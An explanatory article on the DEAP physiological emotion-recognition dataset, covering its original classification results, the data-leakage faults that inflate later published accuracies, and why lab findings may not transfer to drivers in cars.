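The original Twente files store skin conductance in nanosiemens, a unit of conductance, while the Geneva files use ohms, a unit of resistance. A conductance of 5 µS therefore appears as 5,000 in the Twente files and 200,000 in the Geneva files. When a person sweats more, the Twente value rises and the Geneva value falls, so combining the original files without converting them would give a model contradictory information about sweating. A processed version of the dataset converts all these readings to ohms.

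Each session began with two minutes of rest. For each of the 40 clips, participants saw a cross for five seconds, watched the one-minute clip and then rated it. Halfway through, they had a break for biscuits and caffeine-free drinks. They rated valence, arousal, liking and dominance (how much in control they felt). They could click anywhere between 1 and 9, so a rating of 6.3 was possible. At the end, they rated how well they knew each song.

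DEAP therefore contains 1,280 one-minute recordings, or about 21 hours. Each recording has a single rating for valence and another for arousal.

### Mild feelings, especially at low arousal

The table shows the average ratings for the four groups of clips. Familiarity is rated from 1 to 5 and the other measures from 1 to 9.

| Intended effect | Valence | Arousal | Liking | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
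| Unpleasant, low arousal | 4.2 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| Unpleasant, high arousal | 3.7 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Pleasant, low arousal | 6.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Pleasant, high arousal | 6.6 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 3.1 |

The differences between the groups were in the intended directions and statistically significant, but modest. Average arousal ranged only from 4.3 to 5.9, although individual ratings varied much more. Average valence ranged more widely, from 3.7 to 6.6.

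The clips rarely produced strong valence at low arousal, so DEAP has few strong examples of states such as boredom and contentment. On a plot of arousal against valence, the clips form a C, with its arms reaching towards high arousal and its back near the neutral middle. The sad, quiet clips had an average valence of 4.2, less than a point below the middle of the scale. Some pleasant clips that the team had chosen as calm were more arousing than the online ratings had suggested. Koelstra and colleagues point out that standard collections of emotional pictures and sounds have the same shape.

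Valence also correlated with how much people liked a clip, at 0.62 on average, and the unpleasant, high-arousal clips were both the least liked and the least familiar. Someone who dislikes Napalm Death could therefore give much the same valence rating as someone whom the music makes angry. But valence and liking sometimes differed. The unpleasant, low-arousal clips had an average liking of 5.7, presumably because people can enjoy a sad song.

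### One model for each person

Koelstra and colleagues first examined how EEG activity varied with the ratings. Averaged over all participants, the correlations were seldom stronger than ±0.1. Correlations for individuals reached about 0.5, but the same electrode and frequency band could have a positive correlation in one person and a negative one in another. The team therefore trained a separate model for each participant.

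They split each person's ratings into "high" and "low" at the middle of the scale and calculated 216 features from the EEG and 106 from the peripheral signals (all the body signals other than EEG). To discard features that differed little between the two classes, they calculated

J = |μ₁ − μ₂| / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are a feature's averages in the high and low classes, and σ₁ and σ₂ are its standard deviations. They kept features with a J above 0.3. If the variance is 1 in both classes, a feature whose averages differ by 0.8 has a J of 0.4 and stays, while one whose averages differ by 0.4 has a J of 0.2 and goes.

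The remaining features went into a naive Bayes classifier, which calculates a score for each class c from the features f₁ to fₙ:

score(c) = p(c) × p(f₁ | c) × p(f₂ | c) × … × p(fₙ | c)

The first term is the share of training clips in that class. Each other term measures how typical one feature's value is of the class, assuming the values follow a bell curve. The classifier assigns the clip to the class with the higher score.

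Suppose a participant rated 23 of the 39 training clips high in arousal and 16 low, and the classifier uses only heart rate. Heart rate averaged 74 beats a minute in the high clips and 70 in the low ones, with a standard deviation of 4 in both. If it is 75 in a new clip, the height of each class's bell curve at that value, relative to its peak, is 0.97 for high and 0.46 for low. Multiplying these by each class's share of the training clips, 0.59 and 0.41, gives 0.57 and 0.19, so the classifier labels the clip "high", with a probability of about 75%.

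The method is "naive" because it treats every feature as independent evidence. DEAP's features included both average heart rate and the average interval between beats, which carry nearly the same information. The classifier therefore counts that evidence twice, which can make it too confident.

For each participant, the researchers trained the model on 39 clips, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 40 clips. They averaged the results over the 32 people. This tests whether a model can recognise a person's response to a new clip after training on 39 rated clips from the same person and session. Unlike a leave-one-subject-out test, it does not estimate how well the model would work for someone it had not been trained on.

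### What the original test found

The table gives the average accuracy and average F1 score. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well a model recognises both classes. "Video content" refers to a model that used only the clip's sound and picture.

| Method | Arousal accuracy | Arousal F1 | Valence accuracy | Valence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peripheral signals | 57.0% | 0.533 | 62.7% | 0.608 |
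| EEG | 62.0% | 0.583 | 57.6% | 0.563 |
| Video content | 65.1% | 0.618 | 61.8% | 0.605 |
| Always the person's more common class | 64.4% | 0.389 | 58.6% | 0.368 |
| Random guesses in proportion to the classes | 56.2% | 0.500 | 52.5% | 0.500 |

The body signals were more accurate than the majority baseline only when peripheral signals were used to classify valence. The gain was 4.1 percentage points, or fewer than two more clips out of 40 classified correctly for each person. For arousal, peripheral signals were 7.4 points below the baseline, and EEG was below it for both valence and arousal.

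Participants rated an average of 59% of clips high in arousal, but the majority baseline, which always guesses each participant's more common class, is right 64.4% of the time. It exceeds 59% because some participants rated most clips low. For someone who rated only 35% of clips high, always guessing "low" is right 65% of the time. Koelstra and colleagues note that the baseline is slightly generous, because a real program would have to estimate the more common class from the training clips.

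Across arousal, valence and liking together, the model based on video content did significantly better than the models based on either EEG or peripheral signals. All of these models were trained on the same viewer's ratings of the other 39 clips. Combining video content with peripheral signals raised the F1 score for valence to 0.652, a statistically significant gain, so the peripheral signals added some information that the video lacked.

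Peripheral signals predicted valence better than arousal, the reverse of what the physiology of sweating and heartbeat would suggest. This is probably because they included activity in the smile muscle, which increases with pleasant feelings. They also included eye movements, and Koelstra and colleagues report results only for the whole set of signals, so the contribution of each sensor is unknown. No wristband measures the smile muscle or eye movements, so the 62.7% accuracy for valence doesn't show what a watch could achieve.

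### Why a constant guess has high accuracy but a low F1 score

Koelstra and colleagues relied on F1 because the high and low classes were unequal. F1 combines precision and recall. For the high class, precision is the share of the clips labelled "high" by the model that really were high, and recall is the share of the truly high clips that the model found. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

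The team calculated F1 separately for the high and low classes and averaged the two.

If a participant rated 26 clips high and 14 low, a program that always answers "high" is right for 26 of the 40, or 65%. Its precision for the high class is 0.65 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.79. But it identifies none of the low clips, so its F1 for that class is 0. The average of the two F1 scores is 0.39, almost exactly the majority baseline's F1 for arousal in DEAP.

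A model that correctly identified 16 of the high clips and nine of the low ones would have a slightly lower accuracy, 62.5%, but a much higher average F1.

| Program | Accuracy | F1, high class | F1, low class | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "high" | 65% | 0.79 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Model that uses the signals | 62.5% | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Guessing at random, in proportion to how often each class occurs, gives an expected F1 score of 0.5. Koelstra and colleagues tested whether three methods scored higher than that across participants for each of three ratings. Eight of the nine results were significantly higher, and the exception was liking estimated from EEG.

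The signals therefore contained some information about how people felt. For arousal, however, the F1 score for the peripheral signals was only 0.533, and a program that ignored the sensors would have been right more often. Both can be true because a model can detect a weak pattern but give it too much weight, as naive Bayes tends to do when its features overlap.

Many later researchers did not follow the original paper's example. Kukhilava, Tsmindashvili and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, reviewed 216 papers and found that 98.8% of the experiments reported accuracy, but only 21.9% reported any form of F1. An F1 score can also mislead if a paper doesn't say which class it is for. Rahmani, Berkvens and Weyn (2025), in *Seismocardiography for Emotion Recognition*, examined 18 studies that used DEAP's pulse or breathing signals. Ten gave an F1 score, but seven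 of those did not specify the class. In the example above, the constant guess would get a respectable-looking F1 of 0.79 if a paper reported only the high class.

The cut-off between high and low ratings also affects accuracy. Kukhilava and colleagues found seven definitions of this cut-off in papers on DEAP. If ratings up to 5 count as low, always answering "high" is right for 56.5% of the valence ratings. If only ratings up to 4 count as low, the same answer is right for 72.2%. The original paper's baseline was 58.6% rather than 56.5% because its constant guess could differ between participants.

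### Repeating the test with a chest-worn accelerometer

Rahmani and colleagues repeated the original analysis to see whether a simpler sensor could replace the laboratory equipment. They first applied the same features, classifier and test to DEAP's peripheral signals. This reproduced the original findings, with F1 scores of 0.606 for valence and 0.542 for arousal, against 0.608 and 0.533 in the original. Accuracy for arousal was higher than in the original, at 61.6%, but still below the majority baseline.

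They then used the EmoWear dataset, which Rahmani, Symons and colleagues (2024) introduced in *EmoWear*. Its 49 participants wore portable sensors while watching video clips, including 38 of the 40 used in DEAP. The researchers analysed data from 42 participants, excluding those with missing or unsuitable accelerometer data and three whose ratings fell almost entirely into one class.

The new sensor was an accelerometer on the chest. Each heartbeat makes the chest wall vibrate, and software can time the beats by finding the small peak in the signal when the aortic valve opens. Breathing also moves the chest, but more slowly. To isolate breathing, the researchers kept only movements that repeated 9 to 21 times a minute (0.15 to 0.35 Hz). So one accelerometer could provide both heart and breathing features.

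The table compares three of the setups. The first is closest to the original DEAP test but has no face or shoulder sensors. Logistic regression is the type of classifier used in the worked example of a wristband's estimate.

| Signals and classifier | Valence accuracy | Valence F1 | Arousal accuracy | Arousal F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse, breathing, skin conductance and temperature; naive Bayes | 58.1% | 0.558 | 60.9% | 0.547 |
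| Accelerometer only; naive Bayes | 54.3% | 0.522 | 58.7% | 0.520 |
| Accelerometer only; logistic regression | 57.5% | 0.564 | 58.6% | 0.555 |
| Always the person's more common class | 58.0% | 0.366 | 63.6% | 0.386 |

The accelerometer's F1 scores were significantly better than chance with logistic regression but not with naive Bayes. Timing heartbeats from chest vibrations worked about as well as using an ECG or pulse sensor, as long as a separate belt measured breathing. Results were slightly worse when the accelerometer also measured breathing.

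Rahmani and colleagues conclude that a single chest-worn accelerometer can support emotion recognition. It did detect some information about emotion, but its accuracy was below the majority baseline for both valence and arousal. No setup they tested, even with more sensors, beat that baseline for arousal. They also chose logistic regression after comparing several classifiers on the whole of EmoWear, so its results may be slightly optimistic.

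The comparison with DEAP fits the idea that facial sensors help with valence. In the closest matching setup, the F1 score for valence was 0.558 without facial sensors and 0.606 in the repeat of the DEAP analysis. This evidence is only suggestive, because the participants and recording equipment also differed.

More complex models did not help. Deep networks reached an F1 of about 0.98 on the clips used to train them but only 0.40 to 0.45 on new clips, because each model had just 37 clips to learn from and largely memorised them. Some participants were easy to classify and others hard, whichever sensors the researchers used.

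The clips may be part of the problem. *FEEL* (2026), a comparison of physiological emotion datasets, found that EmoWear had some of the lowest scores in four-class classification. The paper suggests that video clips alone may cause responses too weak to tell apart. DEAP uses almost the same clips, and its narrow range of average arousal is consistent with that explanation.

### Who uses DEAP, and on what terms

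DEAP has nevertheless become a standard test, mainly for EEG. It accounted for 51% of dataset use in the studies covered by *EEG-based emotion recognition systems; comprehensive study*. For *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025) searched for papers on EEG and emotion, using "DEAP" as one of their keywords. After filtering, they had 11 papers from 2017 and 146 from 2023. In 2026, *Cross-subject generalization for EEG emotion recognition* reported that most research into recognising emotions in new people relies on a few classic datasets, and listed DEAP first.

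High published accuracies on DEAP therefore often come from EEG recorded with a 32-electrode cap, not from signals that a watch could record. *Subject Identity Confounds qEEG Emotion Recognition on DEAP and DREAMER* reports that some later EEG results are close to 90%, far above those in the original DEAP paper.

The dataset is free to researchers, but they must apply for access. To get a username and password, applicants print, sign and scan a licence agreement and email it to Queen Mary University of London. Rahmani and colleagues describe the licence as limited to research, which appears to prevent a carmaker from training a commercial product on the recordings. Access may also have become harder. In December 2025 dkNET, which runs a registry of research resources, listed the DEAP website as no longer in service.

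## Why many published DEAP accuracies are too high

Koelstra and colleagues' models classified about 60% of DEAP's clips correctly in 2012. Papers from 2025 and 2026 use the same 1,280 recordings of 32 people, but often report accuracies around 90%. *Application of a parametric supermatrix multi-task multimodal deep learning model* combines EEG with peripheral signals and reports an accuracy of about 95% for valence and an AUROC of 0.99 in each of five rounds of testing.

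Better networks might explain part of the increase, but some recent networks do no better than the original models. *RGB-Style Input Representations for EEG*, also published in 2026, tested eight combinations of network and input. They were right 52% to 59% of the time, and their balanced accuracies were 50% to 54%, little better than guessing. Recent networks differ by almost 40 percentage points on the same recordings, so the first thing to check is how researchers tested them.

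### Two recent claims above 90%

Tsuji, Ono and Futagami (2026), in *EEG-Based Emotion Estimation Model Integrating Structural and Time-Series Information*, trained a separate deep network for each DEAP participant. The networks classified EEG windows into the four quadrants of the valence–arousal plane, a harder task than choosing between high and low, with an average accuracy of 93.2%.

Tsuji and colleagues cut each recording into non-overlapping windows, shuffled them, and used 60% for training, 20% for validation (choosing between versions of a model before the final test) and 20% for testing. A typical clip therefore contributed windows to both training and testing. The researchers describe this split as consistent with standard practice in the field.

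Kokitkar and Ghuli (2026) report accuracies of 90.6% for valence and 91.1% for arousal in *A Multi-Scale Inverted Spatial-Temporal Network for EEG-Based Emotion Recognition*. They say they trained and tested the network on different people. If so, windows from the same recording could not appear in both the training and test data, and the result would be remarkable. But they don't explain how they divided the 32 people into five groups for testing, which data they used to tune the network's settings, or what rating counted as high.

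Valence accuracy also varied surprisingly little across the five rounds, from 89.7% to 91.6%, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Accuracy usually differs far more between DEAP participants. *Personalization Effect on Emotion Recognition from Physiological Data* (Kollia, 2016) tested models on people outside their training data and found a standard deviation in valence accuracy of about 10 points between people. With that much variation, averages over groups of six or seven people would have a standard deviation of about four points (10/√6.4). Accuracies near 100% have less room to vary, so the small spread is a reason for caution but doesn't prove an error.

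Even when researchers say they tested a model on new people, they can mean different things. Kukhilava and colleagues compared two 2024 papers that made this claim using SEED, an EEG dataset of 15 people watching films. One team trained its model on 14 people and tested it on the remaining one, while the other used a fixed 80–20 split. Kukhilava and colleagues have since released EEGAIN, open-source software that runs every step from data cleaning to scoring in a standard way.

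Some papers do not describe how the training and test data were separated. Pan (2025), in *Emotion Recognition Algorithm Based on Multi-Modal Physiological Signal Feature Fusion*, reports 88.2% accuracy on DEAP from EEG and other body signals but does not describe the split. Pan also lists an ECG among DEAP's signals, although the published files have none.

### How shuffled pieces give the answer away

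Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches a model before the test. In research on DEAP, it often happens like this:

1. A participant watches 40 one-minute clips and gives each a single valence rating.
2. Researchers cut each recording into 60 one-second pieces, which makes 2,400 pieces. Every piece gets the rating of its clip.
3. They shuffle the pieces, train the model on 80% of them and test it on the rest.
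4. A test piece from the 31st second of a clip now has about 47 of that clip's other 59 pieces in the training data, probably including the 30th or 32nd second. All of them have the same label as the test piece.

The model can then get the right answer by identifying which clip a piece came from. This is easy because electrode contact, posture and tiredness change over minutes, so pieces recorded a second apart look more alike than pieces from different clips. If the training pieces that most resemble the test piece are all labelled "high", the model predicts "high", even if the signal contains no trace of emotion. The shortcut fails on a new clip, which has no labelled pieces in the training data. It would also fail in a car, where nobody has already rated part of the current minute.

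The problem may be at least as bad for peripheral signals. Skin temperature and the slow level of skin conductance hardly change within a second, so neighbouring pieces would have almost identical values.

Cutting up the recordings doesn't inflate accuracy if all the pieces of a clip go into the same set, either training or test. *A Knowledge Transfer Method from Multi-Channel to Single-Channel EEG* (2026), for example, cuts each DEAP clip into 29 overlapping four-second windows for training, but samples whole clips, so the windows from each clip stay together.

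Khan and colleagues measured how shuffling affects accuracy on DEAP. They built a separate valence model for each participant, using the strength of the EEG in five frequency bands. Their k-nearest neighbours classifier gives each test piece the most common label among the five training pieces most similar to it. They compared shuffling the pieces with holding out all the pieces of one clip for testing, and varied the number of pieces per clip.

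| Pieces per clip | Accuracy with shuffled pieces | Accuracy with whole clips held out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 53% | about 52% |
| 6 | over 90% | about 52% |
| 60 | nearly 100% | about 52% |

When each clip is cut into 60 pieces, the same simple classifier looks almost perfect in the test that allows pieces of one clip in both the training and test data, but barely better than guessing in the other test. The two tests agree when each clip is kept as one piece, because the training data then contains no other pieces from the test clip.

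### The watermelon control

Given these results, shorter pieces could still help a model to detect emotion. To rule this out, Khan and colleagues put a 64-electrode EEG cap on a watermelon and recorded it for more than an hour. They took 40 one-minute stretches, 30 seconds apart, to match the structure of DEAP, and labelled each 0 or 1 at random.

A watermelon has no brain activity and the labels were random, so a valid test should give about 50% accuracy. Shuffling the pieces raised accuracy much as it had on DEAP. The classifier could only have been matching pieces from the same minute by slow changes in the recording.

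The control shows that a model can get a very high score from recordings that contain no information about emotion, though DEAP's EEG may still contain some. It also casts doubt on explanations of what high-scoring models have learned. For example, Tsuji and colleagues' networks for two participants were 90% and 98% accurate but relied on nearly opposite sets of electrodes. The researchers suggest that one person's brain responded mainly to sights and sounds and the other's to bodily sensations, but the networks may have used whichever electrodes had signals that drifted most distinctively from clip to clip.

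The same fault affects other uses of EEG. *CoupleFlow* (2026) concerns models that use EEG to identify which speaker a person is listening to. Putting windows from the same trial in both training and test data raised accuracy by 16.7 to 31.5 points. When the researchers held out whole trials but allowed the same stories in both sets, the gain was at most 2 points. The models therefore gained far more accuracy from recognising the trial than from recognising the story.

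### Choosing features and settings with the test data

Leakage can also occur when researchers keep each clip entirely in either the training set or the test set. Before training, they often select the most useful features and tune the classifier's settings, such as how many neighbours it uses. If the test clips influence either choice, the test is no longer independent.

Khan and colleagues tested these two faults separately. They trained on 70% of each participant's clips and tested on the remaining 30%, or 12 clips. They compared the results of the faulty procedure with those of making every choice from the training clips alone.

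| Procedure | DEAP valence | DEAP arousal | Watermelon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features selected using all clips | 77.4% | 76.8% | 64.0% |
| Features selected using training clips only | 62.2% | 62.5% | 47.0% |
| Settings tuned on test clips | 84.4% | 82.3% | 77.7% |
| Settings tuned on training clips only | 62.5% | 60.7% | 50.5% |

Feature selection inflates accuracy because there are many features and few clips. If each of DEAP's 32 EEG electrodes supplies one value in each of four frequency bands, there are 128 features for 40 clips. At the usual 5% significance level, about six of those features would differ between high and low clips by chance alone. If researchers include the test clips in this comparison, they select features that happen to fit the test clips as well.

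Tuning can inflate accuracy in a similar way. A coin-flipping program has a 7% chance of getting at least nine of 12 test clips right, which is an accuracy of 75%. If researchers try 20 such programs and report the best, the chance that it reaches 75% rises to about 78%. Different settings of a real classifier give related answers, so 20 settings offer fewer than 20 independent chances, but reporting the best result still inflates the accuracy. This explains how data from a watermelon, with random labels, can produce an accuracy of 78%.

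These faults could affect even a paper that tests its model on new people. If a team compares many versions of a network on its test participants and publishes the best result, it has tuned the network on the test data, even if it never trained on those people's recordings. Kokitkar and Ghuli don't identify the data they used for tuning, so their paper could have this problem.

### How common these faults are

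Khan and colleagues also reviewed 101 papers from 2017 to 2023 on recognising emotion from DEAP's EEG. They chose these from the 686 papers their search found, favouring the most cited from each year. Two researchers assessed each paper independently, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

| Fault | Papers with the fault | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of the same clip in training and test data | 58 | 4 |
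| Settings tuned using test data | 33 | 13 |
| Features selected or combined using all the data | 27 | 8 |
| Best features or model chosen by test accuracy | 31 | not given |

At least one of these faults appeared in 88 papers, or 87%. Of those, 42 had one fault, 33 had two, 11 had three and two had all four. Feature selection was especially poor. Of the 37 papers that selected or combined features, only two clearly used the training data alone to do so.

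Readers would have struggled to check the results. Eight papers linked to code or trained models, but most of those links lacked enough material to repeat the experiments. Comparisons with earlier work were also selective. Among 21 papers that built personal models with the same cut-off and had a table of previous results, only four reported a higher accuracy than their own. Thirteen left out at least three better results that other teams had already published.

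Khan and colleagues covered only papers that used EEG alone. They searched one database, Scopus, for English-language journal articles on one dataset, so the 87% may not apply to the whole field. They judged most papers by their written methods, so some teams may have done the work correctly but described it badly, and others may have made mistakes they didn't report. The 87% is a share of papers and doesn't show how much each fault raised the accuracy in a particular paper. The experiments indicate how large the effect can be, but they used a single simple classifier.

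For peripheral signals, the closest evidence is a list of 18 DEAP studies that Rahmani and colleagues compiled. All 18 used pulse or breathing signals, sometimes with EEG. At least seven of the teams mixed all the participants' recordings before splitting them into training and test sets, and two more appear to have done so. Three ran leave-one-subject-out tests, a fourth kept nearly all its training and test participants separate, and two gave no information about the split. Five used a single split with no separate validation data, which makes it easy to tune a model on the test set. Rahmani and colleagues did not check whether pieces of the same clip were in both the training and test sets, so their list doesn't show how common that fault is outside EEG.

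### Personal models and models for strangers

Even without leakage, a model trained on earlier recordings of the person who will use it can be more accurate than one trained only on other people, because people's bodies respond differently. A carmaker could legitimately offer a system that learns from its owner, if the owner were willing to supply ratings.

Researchers should test a model the way it will be used, holding out whole clips for a personal model and whole people for one meant to work for anyone. *Modeling multiscale neural dynamics for EEG-based emotion recognition* (2026) states that the same DEAP participants could appear in both training and validation data. Such a result may be sound, but only for a personal model and only if all windows from the same clip are in either the training or the validation data, not split between them.

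Kollia tried both kinds of model on DEAP, using EEG and peripheral signals together. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. Kollia cut the recordings into one-second windows and calculated 348 features from each. Four of the results are:

| Model | Test data | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
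| One for everyone | Shuffled windows | Four quarters | 81% |
| One per person | Shuffled windows | Four quarters | 88% |
| One for everyone | People outside the training data | Four quarters | 39% |
| One per person | Whole clips held out | High or low | 65% for both valence and arousal |

Accuracy fell from 81% to 39% for two reasons. In the test that gave 81%, the training and test data included windows from the same clips, and they also included the same people. The 39% is poor even for a choice among four classes, because 42% of the windows in Kollia's data belonged to the largest class. Always guessing that class would have been slightly more accurate on people who were not in the training data.

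Kollia raised the 88% for personal models to 92% by giving the rarer classes more weight in training. A standard method from 2016 therefore came within about a point of the 93% that Tsuji and colleagues reported in 2026 with a network designed automatically for each participant. Both results benefited from shuffled windows. The comparison is rough, because Kollia included peripheral signals and set the boundary between high and low at 4.5 instead of 5.

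It is harder to tell from these results how much accuracy a personal model legitimately gains. The 65% is for whole clips, after combining the estimates from their one-second windows. For single windows in the same test, accuracy was about 79% for valence and 77% for arousal. Combining windows normally improves accuracy because some errors cancel out, but here accuracy fell, and Kollia does not explain why. The result for whole clips is much closer to what other researchers have found.

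Kollia then tried a compromise between the two kinds of model, which predicted a person's ratings using only models trained on people with similar tastes. It was right 63% of the time for valence and 56% for arousal, but results for individuals ranged from 43% to 82% for valence and from 13% to 88% for arousal. The method needs some of a new person's ratings to find similar people, so it would not work for someone who has given none. Kollia doesn't mention leaving out the ratings of the test clips when matching people. If they were included, the reported accuracies may be too high.

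Personal data raised balanced accuracy for valence by about 10 points in Alchieri and colleagues' wristband tests, which is clearer evidence that such data help. Khan and colleagues gained more than 40 points by shuffling pieces, but calibration cannot explain that gain because both of their tests used personal models.

### What sound tests on DEAP support

The table brings together results from personal models tested on clips outside their training data. All are for a choice between high and low.

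| Study | Signals | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koelstra and colleagues | Peripheral | 62.7% | 57.0% |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Peripheral | 63.1% | 61.6% |
| Khan and colleagues | EEG | 62.2–62.5% | 60.7–62.5% |
| Kollia | EEG and peripheral | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| Always the person's more common class | None | 58.6% | 64.4% |

The baseline in the last row comes from the original DEAP paper. It applies most directly to the two peripheral studies, which used the same clips and the same test. Kollia used a different cut-off, which changes the share of high ratings, so that paper's arousal result can't be counted as better than the baseline.

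Balanced accuracy is lower, at about 59% for valence and 54% for arousal in Khan and colleagues' EEG models with sound feature selection and tuning. Their 52% in the shuffling experiment came from an untuned classifier on less processed recordings, so it is not the highest accuracy DEAP can support.

The best-supported accuracy for peripheral signals is about 63% for valence and 57% to 62% for arousal, when the model has already been trained on 39 clips rated by the same person. Only the valence result beats the baseline, and facial electrodes probably helped. None of these studies reports a comparable accuracy for peripheral signals alone in people the model was not trained on. A carmaker would need that figure before selling a system meant to work from a driver's first journey.

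## Why results from DEAP may not hold in a moving car

Even if a model were highly accurate on DEAP participants it had not been trained on, that accuracy would apply to people sitting still in front of a screen. Driving changes what causes the emotion, what the body is doing and how long a recording lasts, and a car rarely has the same sensors. Any of these differences can change the signals even when the driver's mood stays the same.

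### From music clips to traffic

Each DEAP clip starts at a known moment, lasts a minute and is rated once. Nothing in a car marks when an emotion begins. Anger at a driver who cuts in may pass in seconds, while worry about a hospital appointment may last the whole journey and have nothing to do with the road. A one-minute window might therefore contain part of an incident and some calm driving, and the model would average the two.

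DEAP's viewers also only had to watch, whereas a driver has to brake and steer, which can raise the heart rate by itself. *Utilizing Deep Learning Towards Multi-modal Bio-sensing and Vision-based Affective Computing* (2019) compared four emotion datasets and found that DEAP's trials were more concentrated near neutral, so a model trained on them has few examples of intense anger or fear.

A model can fail when the situation changes, even if everyone is indoors and the sensors work well. Prajod, Mahesh and André (2024), in *Stressor Type Matters!*, trained three kinds of model to detect stress from heart rate variability in one dataset and tested them on another. In WESAD, the stress came from giving a speech and doing mental arithmetic. In SWELL-KW, it came from email interruptions or a tight deadline during office work. ForDigitStress used mock job interviews, and VerBIO used public speaking.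 The last column of the table shows how often a program would be right if it always gave the more common answer, estimated from the length of each condition.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy of the three models | Always the more common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD | SWELL-KW | 44–48% | 63% |
| SWELL-KW | WESAD | 48–68% | 73% |
| WESAD | ForDigitStress | 74–78% | 56–63% |
| WESAD | VerBIO | 88–91% | about 60% |
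| ForDigitStress | WESAD | 81–82% | 73% |
| VerBIO | WESAD | 76–80% | 73% |

Prajod and colleagues conclude that models transfer between datasets when the type of stress matches. WESAD, ForDigitStress and VerBIO all involve being judged by other people, and the models worked across them despite different sensors. Office work involves a different kind of stress, and the models did worse on it than always guessing the same answer would have.

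Another possible explanation is that SWELL-KW's labels are poor. Its participants did not report high stress in any condition, and models trained and tested within that dataset reached only 63–69%. Speech may also have affected the results. In the other three datasets, the stress condition involved speaking aloud as well as social pressure, and people were mostly quiet otherwise. Talking changes breathing, which changes heart rate variability, so the models may partly have learned to detect speech. In a car, such a model could classify a conversation with a passenger as stress.

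### Movement, heat and light

DEAP participants wore the pulse, skin conductance and temperature sensors on the left hand, which they could keep still while they watched the videos. A driver needs that hand for the wheel. Gripping the wheel presses on the electrodes and blood vessels, and steering and road vibration move them. Even in a simulator, participants in *Tracking Driving Stressors through Multimodal Physiological Monitoring* (Avramidis, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) drove with one hand and wore the sensors on the other to avoid this problem.

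Software can remove some of the resulting faults, but real bodily responses that emotion didn't cause are harder to deal with. The invented classifier from the earlier worked example gives a 27% probability of high arousal for a minute at the person's resting averages. Suppose sun through the windscreen raises the number of brief skin responses from four to seven, and steering round a series of bends raises the heart rate from 68 to 73 beats per minute. The probability rises to 69% and the output becomes "high arousal", although the driver's mood hasn't changed.

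Exertion can also hide a response. Schreiber and colleagues found that skin conductance was hardly higher during a treadmill run than at rest, possibly because sweat interfered with the measurement.

Heart rate is much simpler to estimate than emotion, but even heart rate is difficult to estimate in a car. *PhysDrive* (2025), a dataset for monitoring drivers, includes tests of software that estimates heart rate from video of the face. One model's in-car estimates were wrong by an average of 11 to 14 beats a minute after training on simpler, existing video datasets, and by 6.3 after training on in-car recordings. The correlation between its estimates and the true heart rate rose from about 0.1 to 0.6 with the in-car training. Cameras are more sensitive to changing light than wristbands, so these figures don't apply directly to wearables.

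DEAP's facial electrodes, which probably helped its models estimate valence, may also be less useful during driving. According to *A Spontaneous Driver Emotion Facial Expression (DEFE) Dataset for Intelligent Vehicles* (2020), driving may suppress facial expressions.

### Different sensors and different people

A driver is more likely to wear a wristband than laboratory electrodes. *Human Centered Non Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (2026), a study of real automated driving, used an Empatica E4 wristband with seven inputs: pulse, heart rate, skin conductance, temperature and acceleration in three directions. DEAP has no acceleration channels, so a model trained on it cannot learn which changes in the other signals come from movement.

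*FEEL* compared 19 datasets of skin conductance and pulse, and tested models trained on one type of sensor with recordings from another. The best model trained on laboratory devices had an F1 score of 0.73 on E4 recordings. When models were trained on E4 recordings and tested on laboratory ones, the score fell as low as 0.45. A model trained on DEAP would also go from laboratory devices to a wearable, but 0.73 is the best result from several models and combinations of signals, so a typical result would be lower.

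DEAP's participants were 19 to 37 years old. Heart rate variability usually falls with age, so a cut-off based on young adults could make a calm 65-year-old look stressed unless the system adjusts to the individual. Common heart medicines such as beta blockers slow the heart and could hide an emotional response. *FEEL* also tested models across age groups, and its valence models transferred fairly well, with F1 scores of about 0.67 to 0.73. But its "old" group started at 25, so these results are weak evidence about retired drivers.

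### Slow change during a journey

Some signals change steadily over a long recording, whatever the person feels. The skin under an electrode gradually absorbs moisture, for example, and the cabin may get warmer.

Avramidis and colleagues showed that a model can misclassify this drift as stress. Their 31 participants first drove freely, then faced a series of stressful events, and finally had a recovery period without any. When the researchers adjusted the signals to the first minute of driving, the model distinguished the stressful phase from free driving with an AUROC of 0.768, but it distinguished the recovery period from free driving even better, at 0.803. Its stress estimates also tended to rise during free driving, before the stressful events began.

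The researchers then compared moments soon after an event with other moments in the same phase, which removes most of the drift. The best AUROC was 0.661. To get this score, they adjusted each signal using data from all of the free-driving and stressful phases, which a car would not have until the journey was nearly over.

Drift in a person's signals is less of a problem in the original DEAP test than it would be in a car. For most test clips, the 39 training clips include some recorded before the test clip and some recorded after it, whereas a system in a car can learn only from earlier signals.

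### How to label a driver's feelings

To train a model on drivers instead of DEAP's participants, a researcher needs to know how the drivers felt, and every way of finding out has a drawback.

Asking drivers how they feel while they are driving takes their attention off the road and may change the feeling. One solution is to ask only at quiet moments. In *Long-Term Variability in Physiological-Arousal Relationships for Robust Emotion Estimation*, Sakimura, Nagaya and colleagues (2025) had smartwatches prompt office workers for a rating after they had been still for 50 seconds. The researchers wanted prompt answers and signals with little movement in them, but most of the ratings were calm and pleasant, and they acknowledge that the method probably missed strong emotions. Asking drivers at red lights would have a similar bias, because anger felt on the road may have faded by the time the car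 stops.

Asking drivers about their feelings after the journey is safer than asking while they drive, but they may forget brief feelings or judge them by how the trip ended. A commuter might have to remember 40 minutes, compared with one minute for a DEAP participant.

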